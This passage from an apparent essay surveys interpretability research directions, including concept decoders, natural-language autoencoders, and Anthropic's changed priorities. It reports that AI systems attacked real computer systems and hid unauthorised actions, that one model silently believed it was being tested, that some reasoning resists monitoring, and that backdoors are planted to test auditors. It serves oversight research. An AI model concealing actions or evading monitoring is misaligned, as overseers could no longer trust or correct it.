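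A proxy can also fail without anyone noticing. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, objects that Nanda and colleagues never explain how a researcher would detect such a failure. In their own example, the original misalignment test was also a proxy. People became suspicious because the rate was exactly zero, and they might not have looked further if it had fallen to 5%.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a separate worry that if every interpretability method has to beat methods that ignore the model's internals, the research that survives will be whatever wins those comparisons, which may not be the research that leads to understanding. One commenter on the original post similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its eventual uses. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work.

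Both sides can cite real cases, and the history of science doesn't settle how a safety team should divide its limited time. The pragmatists' stronger argument is the SAE episode, in which a plausible long-term research program went on for months without producing evidence about its central assumption.

### Training a model to explain

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, argues that pragmatists pay too little attention to how networks build complicated things out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious program is indirect and may be impossible. Steinhardt proposes instead to train an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning about another model's internals, and then to get what it has learned into a form that people can use.

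Predictive Concept Decoders are the first example. An encoder turns a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a separate decoder predicts what the model does from that list alone. The two train on large numbers of activations from web text, paired with the model's outputs, and further training teaches the decoder to answer users' questions. Seeing only the list keeps the decoder's answers tied to the activations.

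The training score therefore measures how well the concepts predict behavior, which is sensible but doesn't require the concepts to match the model's own steps. For network A, an encoder could pass on the single concept "exactly one on", and the decoder would predict every output correctly without any information that the network counts. Steinhardt also suggests training assistants to predict the results of interventions. This would be a better test because in network A those results depend on the count.

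*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), uses a different score. One language model is trained to describe an activation vector in words, and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. Both models score better when the rebuilt vector is closer to the original. The idea is the same as an SAE's, but with a paragraph of text instead of a list of feature strengths.

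That score doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a false sentence could score well if it helped the second model rebuild the vector. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the describing model can hallucinate thoughts that weren't there, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which words.

Even so, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with independent methods. The descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, but these checks seem essential because fluent descriptions are easy to believe even when they are wrong.

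### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known group working toward a full decomposition. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that this goal had been the team's primary focus, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now puts more effort into work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into describing what models do at several levels of abstraction.

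One reason to pursue a complete connection is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. If it does, monitoring the model's activations directly would matter more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

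Another reason to pursue a complete connection is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in the context influenced it. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behavior, since alignment training often generalizes poorly.

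These are reasons to do other things first. They don't show that a full decomposition is impossible, and investigators would presumably find one useful. But two of the largest teams in the field no longer treat full decomposition as their main goal.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) is an example of work at a higher level. It found that language models have a privileged set of representations that they can report, deliberately change and use in flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The researchers compare this to conscious access in people, but take no position on whether models have experiences. The finding describes how a whole model is organized, which would be very hard to see from a list of its features or token rules. This is close to what Zou and colleagues had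 in mind.

### Would anyone be able to read it?

Even a perfect account of a large model might be too long to use. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that no person could fully understand such a system, because the world is very detailed and models absorb more of that detail than a human mind can hold. Reading one label per second for the 286,000 neurons that inneratom-ai counted for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take 79 hours.

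The same commenter suggests a weaker goal, that a person could answer any particular question about the model, given plenty of time. That seems more realistic. Much of an account's length comes from facts, and the account could explain once how the model looks up a capital city and list the capitals in a table.

Answering many questions also requires only a small part of the account. The Sonnet 4.5 audit depended on one direction. Gao suggests using bridges from a sparse model to explain a small slice of an existing one. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to study "unlearning", training intended to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead. Someone who only asked the model questions could easily have concluded the knowledge was gone.

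A partial account still needs a test of whatever it leaves out, as the six subcomponents for "The princess lost" showed.

The other reply is that people don't have to do the reading themselves. Cammarata wants AI agents to run huge numbers of experiments on a network's neurons, and Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent pick out relevant neurons using the neurons' descriptions and examples. The commenter's stricter goal rules this out because a person must understand the model without delegating to another system. Delegation is also awkward if the agent is the same kind of system that people are trying to check.

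Steinhardt suggests having agents make claims that people can test. If an agent says that twenty neurons cause a behavior, someone can ablate those neurons and see whether the behavior changes. A report that a model contains nothing dangerous is much harder to check, because the agent may have missed something. Researchers can plant hidden behaviors in a model and count how many the agent finds. Shone and Dunlap used models with planted backdoors to develop their auditing methods. But planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arose on their own.
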